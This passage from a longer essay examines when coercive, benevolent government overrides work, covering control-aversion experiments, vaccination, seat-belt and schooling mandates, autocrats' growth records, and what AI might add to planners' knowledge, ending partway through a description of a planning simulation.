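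All these programs combined force with deception, bad medicine or both. Deception can produce distrust even without force. Black men in the United States used less health care after they learned of the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers had left men with syphilis untreated for decades. In Pakistan, vaccination fell after the Taliban publicized that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign to search for Osama bin Laden. So perhaps honest, competent planners could use force without provoking much distrust. To find out, we need cases of compulsion without deception or bad medicine.

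### The same rule, voted in or imposed

Such cases are easier to create in a laboratory. Some evidence from ordinary life suggests that people follow rules better when they helped make them. For example, farmers break irrigation rules less often if they wrote the rules themselves. But villages that write their own rules may have had more cooperative farmers to begin with.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way around this problem. They put students into groups of four and had them play a game in pairs, changing partners within the group after each round. Each player chose to cooperate or to defect, and received points according to what both had done:

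| Your choice | If your partner cooperates | If your partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, a player always earns more by defecting, although two cooperators do better than two defectors. The fine takes 12 points from anyone who defects against a cooperator, so a player whose partner cooperates now earns more by cooperating too. The incentive is weak, because players can expect to gain from cooperating only if they are about 94% sure that their partner will do the same.

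After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to have the fine. A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether they had the fine and whether their votes had counted, then played ten more rounds. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, some with a fine chosen by their group and others with a fine imposed by the computer.

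The fine increased cooperation 40% more when the group had voted for it. A vote for the fine also shows players that most of the others wanted it, but Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that this information does not explain the difference. Who made the rule seems to matter, even when the rule is identical and everybody knows what it is.

A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirms the result in the original data using a different method. But it reports a new experiment in which the vote made no difference. In that experiment, people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may help mainly when people have to rely on each other. If so, it matters for irrigation or taxes, and perhaps less for whether a man accepts an operation.

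### When one person controls another

In the first experiment, the rule came from a vote or a computer. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied rules imposed by another person in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to a second player, the principal, who received twice that number. The principal could leave the agent free to choose or require a minimum gift. Agents said how much they would give in each case before learning the principal's choice.

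| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift when left free | Average gift when required to give the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The minimum stopped selfish agents from giving nothing, but it made many generous ones give less. A principal who imposed a minimum of 5 points received half of what they would have received by trusting the agent. Most of the agents who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Economists call this reaction control aversion. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that it challenges a core assumption of economics, that people respond positively to incentives.

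Falk and Kosfeld also tried a version in which the rules of the game, rather than the principal, set the 10-point minimum. Agents gave more than they did when a principal had chosen to impose the same limit. So they were reacting much more to being distrusted than to the limit itself.

The effect is smaller in later studies. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the treatments with the two lower minimums three times, with 364 people. The version published in 2012 added a fourth repetition, bringing the total to 476 people. Control again made some agents less generous, but it did not usually backfire overall, because this loss was smaller than what the minimum gained from selfish agents.

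### The price of a decision

People may also mind losing a choice even when nobody has insulted them. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), using an experiment that also paired a principal with an agent. Whoever held the right to decide picked one of two projects and chose how much effort to pay for, with more effort raising the project's chance of success. The principal could keep this right or hand it to the agent, and had to state the minimum effort the agent would have to make for the principal to hand it over.

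At exactly that effort, the principal should be indifferent between two gambles, one where she decides and one where the agent does. The researchers later showed her the same gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision to make, and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to her. If she cared only about money, the two sums would be equal. On average, principals valued the lottery that matched handing over the decision 16.7% more. They had been turning down better gambles to keep the decision. When the researchers raised the stakes, people gave up more.

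Part of this could be a taste for power, because the principal's decision also affected the agent's earnings. But David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found something similar in *The Control Premium* (2014), where people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. After allowing for how likely people thought each answer was to be right, the average participant gave up 8 to 15% of expected earnings to bet on their own.

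### From two dollars to a whole life

These experiments are better evidence of why people respond to control as they do than of how strongly they respond. In the voting experiment, players who both cooperated in all ten later rounds each earned only two dollars more than players who both always defected. The participants had volunteered, and nobody threatened their bodies, their children or their homes. People may care much more about choosing whether to have surgery than about choosing a gamble. They may also put up with a good deal of control if they believe it will save their lives. A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, so it can't show how parents pass a grievance on to their children.

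The direction of the results probably applies best to programs that need people's continued effort. In both the voting game and the gift game, control changed how much people contributed beyond what the rules could enforce. A health worker needs that kind of goodwill to get a mother to come back for a third dose, but a policeman can take a man to a sterilization camp without it. This may be why India could carry out millions of sterilizations in a few months and then had trouble vaccinating children.

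### What a wiser planner could avoid

Much of the damage in these cases was avoidable. The French could have paid for the safer drug and cleaned their needles, and India could have left unmarried men alone. Peru's health workers could have told women that the operation was permanent. But honesty would have meant fewer operations, because some women would have refused, so a health worker with a monthly target would still have had a reason to lie.

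A planner who understood people's reactions could also make compulsion less insulting. People probably resent a general rule less than being singled out by an official, and they may follow a rule more willingly if they voted for it. But the vote must be able to change the outcome, as it could when the students voted on the fine. The Africville meeting could not have saved the neighbourhood.

Losing the decision is a harm that comes from force itself, however skilled or tactful the experts are. In the experiments, people paid about a tenth or a sixth of the stakes to avoid it. A harm of that size would not outweigh a treatment that saves many lives, and a vaccine mandate can raise vaccination even if it annoys people. Nobody has measured this harm for people forced to have an operation or lose their homes, but it is surely greater.

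Force also makes it harder for people to learn whom to trust. When patients can refuse treatment, they can watch what happens to neighbours who accept it, and people gradually come to trust a good treatment. The villagers whom Jamot's teams examined at gunpoint had much less chance to learn this way. When health workers brought a tetanus vaccine to Cameroon in 1990, people resisted it partly because they remembered the sleeping sickness injections. A planner who foresaw this could offer the vaccine and wait for people to see that it was safe, but this would be slow and some people would die in the meantime. Sending soldiers again would be faster, but the next health worker would meet the same resistance.

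## Overrides that achieved their aims, and what a list of failures hides

People can die while governments wait for them to trust a treatment, and governments that refused to wait have sometimes been right. Compulsory vaccination, seat-belt laws, flour fortification and compulsory schooling all met resistance, and each did at least part of what its planners wanted. Some of these rules mainly protect other people, though, so they are weaker evidence about overriding people's choices for their own good.

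### Smallpox, from a five-dollar fine to police cordons

The severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. During an outbreak in 1902, the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered adults to get vaccinated or pay a $5 fine. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused, saying a childhood vaccination had made him very ill. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that a community may defend itself against an epidemic, which is an argument about harm to others. He also said courts could protect anyone whose health made vaccination dangerous. The law's only penalty was the fine, and officials could not vaccinate Jacobson by force.

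Laws of this kind seem to have worked. Woodward and Feemster (1933), in *The Relation of Smallpox Morbidity to Vaccination Laws*, compared American states between 1919 and 1928. States that required vaccination had about 7 cases a year per 100,000 people, while states that had banned compulsory vaccination had about 115. The laws can't explain the whole gap, because legislatures probably banned compulsion where people already disliked the vaccine.

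From 1853, England required parents to have their babies vaccinated against smallpox, and it repeatedly fined some who refused. Tens of thousands of people marched against the law in Leicester in 1885, and from 1898 parents could claim conscientious objection. Leicester's officials, facing mass refusal, relied mostly on finding cases quickly, isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. The town had fewer deaths than supporters of compulsion had predicted.

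The World Health Organization's campaign in India eventually adopted a similar method. Smallpox was still killing well over a million people a year worldwide in the 1960s, and Indian officials had been trying to vaccinate everyone. In the 1970s they increasingly searched for outbreaks, isolated patients and vaccinated the people around them. India recorded 188,003 cases in 1974, 1,436 in 1975 and none in 1976 (Bhattacharya 2007, *Struggling to a monumental triumph*). Better information reduced the need for compulsion, because a team that knows who has met a patient can leave most people alone.

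Officials used more force against the last smallpox outbreaks. In January 1975, searchers found a cluster of cases in Pawa Puri, a village in Bihar that several hundred Jain pilgrims visited every day. The Jains there were averse to vaccination, and one infected pilgrim could have carried the disease a long way. Military police helped cordon off affected villages. The same year, health officials arrived with police at a tribal villager's house in Bihar, according to an account by the historian Paul Greenough retold in Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*.

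Bhattacharya (2008) writes in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* that force was the exception in South Asia. He credits the success mostly to field workers who negotiated with villagers and adapted their orders to local conditions. Records of resistance are also somewhat unreliable, because district officials often exaggerated refusals to explain missed vaccination targets. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* recounts that the American epidemiologist William Foege thought people in Nigeria took part mainly because they trusted their own leaders.

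Nobody knows whether the campaign could have finished without the police. A single pocket of refusers could have restarted an epidemic, so the case for force was unusually strong, and it rested on protecting others. The force may also have left resentment that made later vaccination harder. An earlier override was already hindering the vaccinators, since villagers who remembered India's coercive family planning were often wary of them, according to California Healthline's *Bodies Remember*.

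### School requirements and the return of measles

American states require vaccination for school attendance, with exemptions that vary from state to state. Orenstein and Hinman (1999), who reviewed these laws in the journal *Vaccine*, report that Alaska began to enforce its rule during a measles outbreak in 1976. Schools sent home the roughly 8% of students who had no proof of vaccination, and a month later only about fifty were still out. Most of the parents can't have objected very strongly, and had probably just put off a chore until the rule got them to do it.

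A smaller group does object, and California stopped accepting their personal-belief exemptions in 2016. Nyathi and colleagues (2019) compared the state with a weighted mix of other states and estimated that measles vaccination rose by 3.3 percentage points. Nonmedical exemptions fell by 2.4 points. Medical exemptions rose by 0.4 points, so a few families may have found doctors willing to grant them.

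Changes of a few percentage points in the vaccination rate matter because measles spreads so easily. One patient infects about 15 people if nobody around them is immune. If 14 of those 15 are immune, the patient infects only one, so an outbreak stops growing once about 93% of people are immune. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97% of those who get them, so roughly 96% of people need both doses. Health officials usually set the target at 95%.

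MMR coverage among American kindergartners has fallen below the target, from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to government figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Kindergarten MMR Coverage Fell to 92.4% in 2025-2026* (2026). The share of children without the required doses grew from 4.8% to 7.6%, an increase of more than half. More than three-quarters of states are now below the target, according to KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again as exemptions reach record high* (2026) reports that exemptions, mostly for nonmedical reasons, have set a record four years in a row.

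The United States had recorded more than 5,400 measles cases in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status*. On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's official status as free of continuous spread, which it had held since 2000. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports that Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs too.

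In August 2026, Florida's health department proposed loosening its school vaccine rules further by no longer requiring the vaccines against hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib (a cause of meningitis) and pneumococcal disease. It would still require the measles vaccine (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). A legal petition held up the plan in October (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*).

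The return of measles suggests that exemptions can undo a requirement if enough people use them. But distrust of vaccines has grown at the same time, so the decline in vaccination doesn't show how many children the requirements alone had been protecting. The rules protect both vaccinated children and the children around them, and they override the parents' choice. Mill's principle was about adults' decisions for themselves, so it gives parents little protection.

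### Belts, bread and an extra year of school

Seat-belt laws for adults are the clearest case of paternalism among the successes. An unbelted passenger can injure other people in the car, but the person most likely to die is the one who didn't buckle up. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, estimated that American laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and by about 11 points where they needed another reason. The laws saved lives, though fewer than the government had claimed. The study found no significant evidence for some economists' prediction that belted drivers would feel safer and drive worse. Carpenter and Stehr (2008) found that the laws cut traffic deaths among people of high-school age by about 8%.

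Many drivers hated being required to wear seat belts. In 1974 Congress banned a federal requirement that cars not start until the people in front had buckled up. Massachusetts voters repealed their state's belt law in 1986, and the legislature passed a new one in 1994. Britain introduced its law in 1983 for a three-year trial, after which Parliament voted to keep it.

The effect of fortifying flour with folic acid, a B vitamin, is better tested. In a trial published in 1991, Britain's Medical Research Council gave folic acid to women who had already had a pregnancy with a neural tube defect, such as spina bifida. It reduced the risk of another affected pregnancy by 72%. The defect forms in the first four weeks, often before a woman knows she is pregnant, so advice to take a pill usually comes too late. The United States required folic acid in enriched flour from 1998, and government researchers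 estimate that this prevents about 1,300 affected births a year. In Canada, De Wals and colleagues (2007) found the rate of these defects fell by 46% after fortification.

Most people who eat the fortified bread gain little, but the rule also protects others, mainly future babies. Some doctors worried that folic acid would hide a lack of vitamin B12 in older people. Americans can still buy flour without folic acid, provided the label doesn't call it enriched, so people who read labels can avoid it. Britain ran the decisive trial but didn't pass its own requirement until 2024, an example of how governments can also do harm by hesitating to override people.

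The benefits of compulsory schooling are less certain than its popularity suggests. When Britain raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, the share of children leaving at 14 fell from more than half to less than a tenth within a few years. Early studies found the extra year raised later earnings by about 15%. *Forced to Be Rich?* (Devereux and Hart, 2010) used better wage records and found a gain of 4 to 7% for men and none for women. Pischke and von Wachter (2008) found no gain from a similar extra year in Germany, perhaps because pupils there had already learned the basics.

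These studies measure the effect of one extra year of schooling, not the difference between some schooling and none. The earliest laws may not have forced many children into school, since Landes and Solmon (1972) found that American states mostly passed them after attendance had already risen. A government can easily require what most people already do, and people then credit the law with habits it didn't create.

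Schooling laws override parents, and children themselves, mainly for the children's benefit. Some parents resisted because they needed their children's wages, and others objected for religious reasons. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish families take their children out of school after eighth grade.

| Rule | Whom it mainly protects | What refusing usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccination in Massachusetts, 1902 | Others, and the person vaccinated | A $5 fine |
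| School vaccine requirements | The child and other children | An exemption form, or keeping the child out of school |
| Seat-belt laws | The person wearing the belt | A small fine |
| Folic acid in American flour | Future babies | Looking for a different bag of flour |
| Compulsory schooling | The child | Fines for the parents, or teaching the child at home where the law allows it |

### COVID-19 mandates

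COVID-19 vaccine mandates are a harder test because the rules were new, people were angry about them, and the vaccines' protection against infection kept waning. *Coercion and Its Discontents*, a commentary on vaccine policy, concludes from a large literature that mandates work, and quickly. The evidence on COVID-19 varies considerably with the kind of mandate a government imposed.

Canadian provinces began requiring proof of vaccination in places such as restaurants at different times in 2021. In *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake* (2022), Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues used those differences in timing to estimate the rules' effect. They found that weekly first doses rose by more than 60% after a province announced its rule. By the end of October, they estimated, this increase had added at least 790,000 first doses, and as much as five percentage points to a province's vaccination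 rate. They also found gains of several million first doses each in France, Italy and Germany, though those estimates rest on each country's own trend over time.

Rains and Richards (2024) got a different result for American states. They compared vaccination in the two months before and after states imposed mandates on groups such as state employees, and found no significant change, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*. But state employees are a small part of a state's population, so even a very effective mandate for them would barely change the statewide vaccination rate.

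More worryingly, they also found that fewer people got COVID-19 boosters and flu vaccines in states with mandates than in states that had banned vaccine requirements, as we would expect if the mandates had put people off. But *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up* (Fitzgerald, 2024) showed that this result depends on adjusting for how many people in each state had received the original COVID-19 vaccine.

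Suppose 70% of people are vaccinated in each of two states. In the first, all of them volunteered, while in the second, 60% volunteered and a mandate added another 10%. More people in the first state will probably volunteer for a booster, even if the mandate discouraged nobody. By comparing states with equal vaccination rates, the original analysis may have compared enthusiastic states with reluctant ones. When Fitzgerald removed the adjustment for vaccination rates, the results reversed, and states with mandates did better on boosters and on both adult and child flu vaccines. Fitzgerald warns that neither version shows what mandates caused, because the states differed in many other ways.

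Local vaccination rules may have come too late and been too easy to avoid. A study of nine American cities that required vaccination for indoor venues found no consistent rise in first doses or fall in cases or deaths. Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates* quotes a news release in which Elijah Neilson, the study's corresponding author, said that vaccination rates were already high when most of the cities acted, and that many of the remaining unvaccinated people were deeply hesitant. People could also go to a restaurant in the next town. The rules did harm, including the loss of jobs for 1,430 New York City workers whom the city fired for refusing vaccination, according to Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*. Yawn (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccination mandates boosted uptake among health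 care workers*, reports that mandates for health care workers did raise vaccination.

College Covid-19 vaccine mandates at first mainly protected other people, since a vaccinated student was less likely to infect a teacher. As the virus changed, the vaccines did less to stop transmission, but some American colleges still required boosters, as Undark's *Did College Covid-19 Vaccine Mandates Go Too Far?* (2023) describes. The mandates had gradually become paternalistic, because by then they mostly protected healthy young people from a disease that seldom harmed them badly.

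State legislators also reacted by introducing many more bills against vaccine requirements after the pandemic, and nearly one in ten of the bills researchers tracked became law, according to CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests*. If those laws lead to more measles, a full account of the COVID-19 mandates should include some of those cases.

### Ten disasters out of how many?

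These successes rarely appear in books about overconfident planners. Scott, for one, chose his cases because they had failed, which introduces selection bias.

Suppose a historian finds ten disasters. They mean very different things depending on how many programs governments tried:

| | 20 programs in all | 1,000 programs in all |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 10 | 10 |
| Failure rate | 50% | 1% |
| Successes per disaster | 1 | 99 |
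| Harm from an average disaster that would cancel out all the successes | Equal to the gain from 1 success | Equal to the gain from 99 successes |

A planner would need a very good reason to proceed with a failure rate of 50%. But even a 1% failure rate can cause more harm than good. If each success prevents 100 injuries and each failure causes 10,000, then in 1,000 overrides, the 990 successes prevent 99,000 injuries and the ten failures cause 100,000.

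Nobody knows how many benevolent overrides there have been, partly because it's unclear what to count. Seat-belt laws could count as one program or dozens, one for each state that has them. People also stop noticing successes. Pellagra, the vitamin deficiency that Davenport mistook for a hereditary disease, once killed thousands of Americans a year. It was already declining when governments began requiring niacin in flour and bread in the 1940s, and it is now so rare that few people know about the requirement.

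But some failures are missing from the list too. Swedish and Japanese officials sterilized people for decades while the victims kept quiet, and a historian writing in 1960 might have counted both programs as successes. So both the number of programs and the number of disasters are uncertain.

A failure rate for one kind of program is more useful than a rate for all of them. Scudder surveyed 44 large dams and found that most resettled people ended up worse off at 36 of them. The dams weren't a random sample, but he didn't choose them because they had failed. A government planning a dam should give more weight to that result than to the record of fortified flour.

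### Counting autocrats

Political economists have come closer to a full count by studying autocrats, rulers who face few checks on their power. Admirers of the "benevolent autocrat" usually point to countries that grew fast, such as Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew. Starting from the successes creates selection bias in the opposite direction.

Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, looked at developing countries between 1960 and 2008. Nine of the ten countries that averaged more than 4% growth per person a year were autocracies, but this is a weaker argument for autocracy than it sounds, because only about 10% of all 89 autocracies grew that fast. The economies of another ten autocracies shrank by more than half a percent a year. Of the 13 democracies, one (about 8%) averaged more than 4% growth, and none shrank by more than half a percent. *The New York Times* published about seven times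 as many articles per country about the most successful autocracies as about the least successful ones, though part of that gap must reflect China's size.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested a much larger group, 661 autocrats worldwide between 1858 and 2010. They compared average growth under each ruler with growth across all countries and years. Growth varies for reasons no ruler controls, so some rulers will look excellent by luck. At their cutoff, luck alone should make 2.5% of rulers look significantly good and 2.5% significantly bad.

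| | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Autocrats with unusually high growth | 2.5%, about 17 | 3.3%, about 22 |
| Autocrats with unusually low growth | 2.5%, about 17 | 6.8%, about 45 |

Chance could easily explain the small excess of high-growth autocrats, but not the excess of low-growth ones. The comparison might still be unfair to an autocrat who inherited a poor and badly run country, so Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after rulers took power. Growth under the apparently successful autocrats was not noticeably different from growth just before they arrived, so they had mostly inherited economies that were already growing fast. Growth got worse under the apparently bad ones.

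This is only a rough proxy for the record of benevolent overrides. Many autocrats wanted money or power for themselves, and Rizio and Skali can't separate them from the sincere ones. An autocrat can also leave people alone in most matters, while elected governments ran Canada's residential schools and Sweden's sterilization program. Growth figures also leave out most of what people in the earlier cases lost. If a family had to give up its language and then earned more, the figures would show only the higher wages.

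The result does make it harder to believe that planners do well when nobody can stop them. In the University of Chicago's *Personalist Penalty*, Christopher Blattman and his colleagues later found that slow growth under autocracy is concentrated in countries where one person rules with few constraints. Autocracies with working parties, legislatures or other limits on the leader grew about as fast as democracies.

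### What the successes have in common

Six traits seem to separate most of the successes from most of the disasters:

| Trait | A success that had it | A failure that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Small burden | Buckling a belt takes a few seconds | Carrie Buck could never have another child |
| Shared goal | Drivers also want to survive a crash | Cree parents wanted their children to keep speaking Cree |
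| Testable effect | Hospitals can count babies with spina bifida | No agreed test could show that a diagnosis of feeblemindedness was wrong |
| Reversibility | Britain tried its belt law for three years | The Tonga's valley is under a lake |
| Exemptions | Amish families could leave school early | Japanese doctors could operate on people who refused |
| Answerable officials | Massachusetts voters repealed their belt law | Tanzania's government abolished the elected councils |

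This list is suspiciously neat. Six traits that can each be present or absent allow 64 combinations, but there are only a couple of dozen well-described programs in the historical record. Anyone who already knows how those programs ended could probably find six traits that sort them correctly, and might find six others that sort them just as well.

Some of the traits are also hard to judge in advance. Rose thought Africville's residents would be better off leaving, though he didn't think the burden was small, and he would probably have said that they shared his goal. Observers often treat a lack of resistance as evidence that people shared a goal, in which case the "trait" is part of the outcome.

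The list has some independent support. In 2002 the ethicist James Childress and colleagues proposed conditions, reached mainly by moral argument, for overriding people in the name of public health. Among other things, the measure should work, its benefits should outweigh its burdens, and officials should use the least intrusive option and justify it publicly. In the voting experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, people cooperated more under a rule they had chosen, which also supports having officials answer to voters.

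The Supreme Court had proposed an even earlier test in *Jacobson*. Harlan required a real danger to the public, a measure that addressed it, and protection for people the measure would injure. He wrote before nearly all the disasters in the earlier sections, so he can't have fitted his test to them. But in 1927 Holmes cited *Jacobson* as precedent for sterilizing Carrie Buck, writing that the principle behind compulsory vaccination "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Even with sensible conditions to apply, a confident court decided that a bad program met them.

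Other cases don't fit the list. Jamot's teams used soldiers and a dangerous drug and allowed no exemptions, yet they helped end an epidemic of sleeping sickness. The children whom Chicago moved by demolishing their homes did better on average, although the burden was large and the demolition was irreversible. Prohibition had several of the traits and still failed. Elected legislators approved it, Americans could still drink at home or take wine at communion, and anyone could see its effects on drinking and crime. Congress and the states repealed it after 13 years, so reversibility and accountable officials may do more to end a failed program than to make one succeed.

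"Answerable officials" has to mean officials who answer to the people they override. Sweden, Canada and the United States held elections throughout, but their officials didn't meet that standard. Patients in institutions had little voice, and until 1960 Canada didn't let most First Nations people vote in federal elections unless they gave up their legal status. Legislators have to obey the seat-belt laws they pass, and most send their own children to school and eat the same bread as everyone else, but no member of Canada's parliament expected a truancy officer to take his own children to a residential school.

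The most useful trait to check may be whether the people who make a rule also have to live under it, because an outsider can usually tell before the program starts. But this trait, like the others, was identified by looking at cases whose outcomes were already known. A fair test would take a random sample of old programs, give readers only the documents written before each one began, and ask them to score each program on the traits without knowing the outcome. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

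## What AI could add to planners' knowledge, and what would remain

The dispute over whether planners can know enough began with the planning of whole economies. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, argued that a socialist state could not sensibly choose between ways of making things, because without private owners to trade machines and factories there would be no market prices for them. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for each good, then raise it if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus. Factory managers would respond to these prices as they would to market prices.

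Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that economists had already worked out the mathematics of the best plan, in which any two goods trade off at the same rate in every use. If a tonne of copper can replace two tonnes of steel in one factory and three in another, the factories can swap copper for steel and both gain. A planner with all the figures could find every such swap, but Hayek argued that nobody has them all. Much of the knowledge needed is about "particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty lorry or surplus stock in a warehouse. Millions of people each hold a little of it, and it changes daily. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users cut back without needing to know why.

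Lange thought computers had settled the matter. In an essay that appeared in 1967, two years after his death, he wrote that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. He and Hayek had different shortages in mind. A planner can lack four things, and AI supplies some of them much better than others:

| What the planner lacks | Example | What AI supplies now |
|---|---|---|
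| Computing power | Balancing the needs of thousands of industries | Nearly all of it |
| Dispersed facts | Which Tanzanian fields had poor soil | A lot, if someone has recorded them |
| Unspoken skill | How a farmer can tell that it is time to plant | Some, and the amount is growing |
| Preferences that people form only by choosing | Whether an Africville family would like living in a flat across town | Guesses based on similar people |

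Lange was right about the arithmetic, and the size of the calculation is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) solved the basic accounts of an invented economy with 2,600 industries in about eight thousandths of a second. Nothing in that economy changed during the calculation, so the task was much simpler than running a country.

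AI also collects many facts that used to stay local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that software at Walmart's headquarters can now track stock that Hayek expected only a local shopkeeper to know about. By 2025, AI models could read up to a couple of thousand pages at once, so they could use far more of an organization's records.

Some facts never reach planners' records because the people who know them don't realize they matter. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026) gives the example of a programmer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The programmer thinks of this as a technical detail, so nobody recognizes the privacy problem. A copper shortage shows up in the price of copper, but Gogoll argues that no similar signal collects what people know about possible harms. An AI that read both the code and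 the privacy policy might well notice that they conflict. It would have more trouble finding such facts in a village, where much less is written down.

Unspoken skill, which Scott calls local knowledge, is harder to collect. Still, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that learn experts' rules of thumb from transcripts of their work and records of their eye movements. In 2025 they thought people were still better at rare cases, such as recognizing an unusual disease on a scan, but expected this advantage to shrink.

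Preferences are the hardest of the four. Online shops predict most people's purchases quite well, but those of people with unusual tastes less well. And a family that has never lived in a flat may have no settled opinion of flats to give in a survey. Human planners tend to fill such gaps with their own ideals, as the patient planners in Cologne did. An AI that had learned from millions of people's choices would probably make that mistake less often, though it might still assume that an unusual family wants what most families want.

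### Who should hold the decision

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turned Hayek's argument into a mathematical model and asked what happens when AI makes local knowledge easier to move. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. No contract can cover everything, so it matters who owns each café. A manager who owns her café has more to gain from learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat than one who doesn't, because she can fall back on the café if she and headquarters fail to agree.

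Suppose first that nobody else can acquire her knowledge. Owning the café then doesn't improve headquarters' bargaining position, because the café is worthless without her. Giving her ownership makes her work harder without reducing headquarters' motivation, so the chain earns more. Control should therefore go to whoever holds the knowledge that cannot be transferred, as Hayek thought.

Now suppose that AI records what she knows, so headquarters can run the café without her. Central ownership has a new advantage, because headquarters can coordinate the two cafés. Whether this is worth more than her lost motivation depends on two numbers. Lambda (λ) is how many times more valuable her extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Alpha (α) is the share of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that she could produce alone in her own café. Central ownership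 is sure to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from how the model divides the earnings. Each party receives the average of what it adds, over all the orders in which the parties could have joined the business. In that average, what the manager can do alone counts three times as much as what she can do with headquarters but without the other manager. If she could produce 20% of the value alone, α is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 1.6. The formula then guarantees that headquarters should own the café only if coordination makes her effort more than 60% more valuable. Ownership by headquarters might be better even below that point, since the formula leaves out headquarters' own extra motivation.

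AI can also lower the threshold that λ must exceed by letting headquarters keep track of more cafés. Suppose the chain has 100 cafés, α is still 0.2, and headquarters can process information from only half of them. In the version of the model for larger firms, λ must then exceed about 2.4. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, λ must exceed only about 1.2.

Some businesses began centralizing this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider this growth consistent with their theory, though cheaper shipping or weak competition law could also explain some of it.

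Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as easily move knowledge from the center to local operators. In a franchise, many of the local routines are already in a manual, while the unwritten skill in marketing and supply is often at headquarters. If AI can transfer that skill, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without a head office. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and phones did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

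Goldfarb's point matters here because experts justify overrides by claiming to know more than the people they override. An official could use AI to learn which fields are too dry for maize, but so could the farmer. If both have it, the official's advantage shrinks, and the farmer still knows more about her own family. That advantage grows if only the official has the AI.

The café model is also a poor guide to overriding people, because nobody in it gets overridden. Headquarters and the managers agree at the start on who will own what, so a manager who expects to lose can hold out for better terms. The model also includes only what the business produces, so it leaves out a manager's willingness to earn a little less to run her own café. People in experiments showed a similar preference when they gave up money to keep control of a decision.

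### A planner that won every time

Fernández Salguero compared planning with markets in a computer simulation published in June 2026. Each simulated world had 150 industries, 140 firms and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner received slightly inaccurate demand figures, worked out what every industry had to produce, and gave priority to essential goods. In the first of two market designs, firms responded to prices that rose and fell with demand. The second smoothed prices more and added some backup supply. A separate part of the program scored each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet need, inequality, corruption and pollution.

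The planner's average loss (lower is better) was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the market with backup supply and 0.31 for the ordinary market. The planner also did better than both markets in five further test worlds and in 100 extra ones, and a search found no conditions that would make it do worse.

Fernández Salguero says this does not show that planning is superior, and gives several reasons:

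- The planner used a table of what each industry needs from the others. The firms never had to buy inputs at all, so the two systems were not working with the same technology.
- The program placed firms in industries at random. In a typical world, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, and no firm could move into them.
- The planner had a rule for supplying essential goods, which the scoring rewarded heavily. The markets had no reserves or rationing that could do the same job.
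- The program set the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever it did.
- Most of the test worlds came from the same few types as the original ones.

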